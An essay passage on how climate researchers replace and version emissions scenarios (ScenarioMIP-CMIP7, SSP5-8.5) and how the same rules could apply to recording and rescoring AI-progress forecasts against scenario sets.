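Climate researchers now have a scenario with such a change of course. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven emissions scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. Two of them, High and High-to-Low, have similar emissions until the middle of the century. In High-to-Low, countries then cut carbon dioxide emissions to net zero by 2100, perhaps because of the climate damage they have seen.

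The modellers based the main version of High on SSP3, the world of regional rivalry, and the main version of High-to-Low on SSP5, which has the technology and institutions for a rapid reversal. The two scenarios therefore describe very different societies, even though their emissions in 2050 are nearly the same.

Van Vuuren and colleagues also asked modellers to exclude the effects of climate damage on society from all seven scenarios. Other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage, so including it from the start would count it twice. The team therefore calls the High scenario plausible only on the assumption that climate change has no such effects. The Take-Off scenario needs a similar warning, because it is plausible only if nobody stops the race after seeing how dangerous the systems are.

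### How climate researchers replace scenarios

Climate researchers have replaced their scenarios before, when the SSPs succeeded SRES, a set published in 2000 and named after the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. A2 (a divided world with high population growth) corresponds roughly to SSP3, B1 to SSP1, B2 to SSP2, and the fossil-fuel version of A1 to SSP5. SSP4 has no close SRES counterpart. Each SRES scenario came with its own emissions, whereas researchers can combine an SSP with several levels of warming. To carry over an old A2 study, an analyst therefore has to choose both an SSP and a level of warming.

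SSP5-8.5, the highest pathway in the previous round of climate modelling, combines SSP5 with a radiative forcing of 8.5 W/m² in 2100. It caused a long dispute because critics argued that its emissions were implausibly high. Van Vuuren and colleagues now agree that such emissions have become implausible, because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have followed a lower path. Many of the old low pathways have also failed to match emissions trends since 2020.

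One of those reasons, policy, is itself a response to climate risk. If policy helped to rule out the worst pathway, that doesn't show that researchers were wrong to study it. Van Vuuren and colleagues still include a High scenario, with lower emissions than SSP5-8.5, to study extreme weather and possible tipping points. They stress that this scenario isn't business as usual, and acknowledge that plausibility is a subjective judgement and that the real future could fall outside their range.

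A scenario set can be out of date before anyone uses it if it takes too long to produce. In the previous round, turning emissions scenarios into finished climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, so the first five projected years had already passed. The new scenarios use historical emissions data up to 2023, and their narratives take effect from 2026.

The team did not try to match the new scenarios to the old levels of forcing. It prefers to use a separate set of standard experiments to study how climate models have changed between rounds. Analysts of AI forecasts could similarly keep a fixed sample of forecasts and score it against every new set of scenarios. Because the forecasts stay the same, any change in their assignments comes from the new scenarios or the scoring.

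### A rule for versions

To be usable, an entry needs the narrative's name, the set it comes from and the dates of both the set and the assignment, as in "Slow Burn, UK set of June 2026, scored October 2026." The analyst should keep the old assignments when a new set appears, and score the forecasts again whenever events make a defining assumption obsolete. New scores go in a new column beside the old ones.

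An assumption is overtaken only when events contradict it. Slow Burn assumes that progress slows only after 2028, so rapid progress in 2026 doesn't contradict it. If an assumption becomes implausible without being contradicted, that is a good reason to change the next edition, as with the highest emissions pathway, but people will disagree about when an assumption has become implausible.

A forecaster's new answer also needs its own entry, rather than overwriting the old one. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked its panel about AI's impact on society by 2040, repeating a question from its first survey in 2025. Keeping both sets of answers shows how the panel's views changed.

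A forecast that has already failed must still count as wrong when it is scored again. Suppose someone predicted in 2025 that AI would not get past four-hour software tasks before 2030, and a scorer put the forecast in the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario. AI has already passed that length, so the forecast should stay in Progress Stalls, marked as wrong, even if a later set of scenarios includes a stall with a higher limit.
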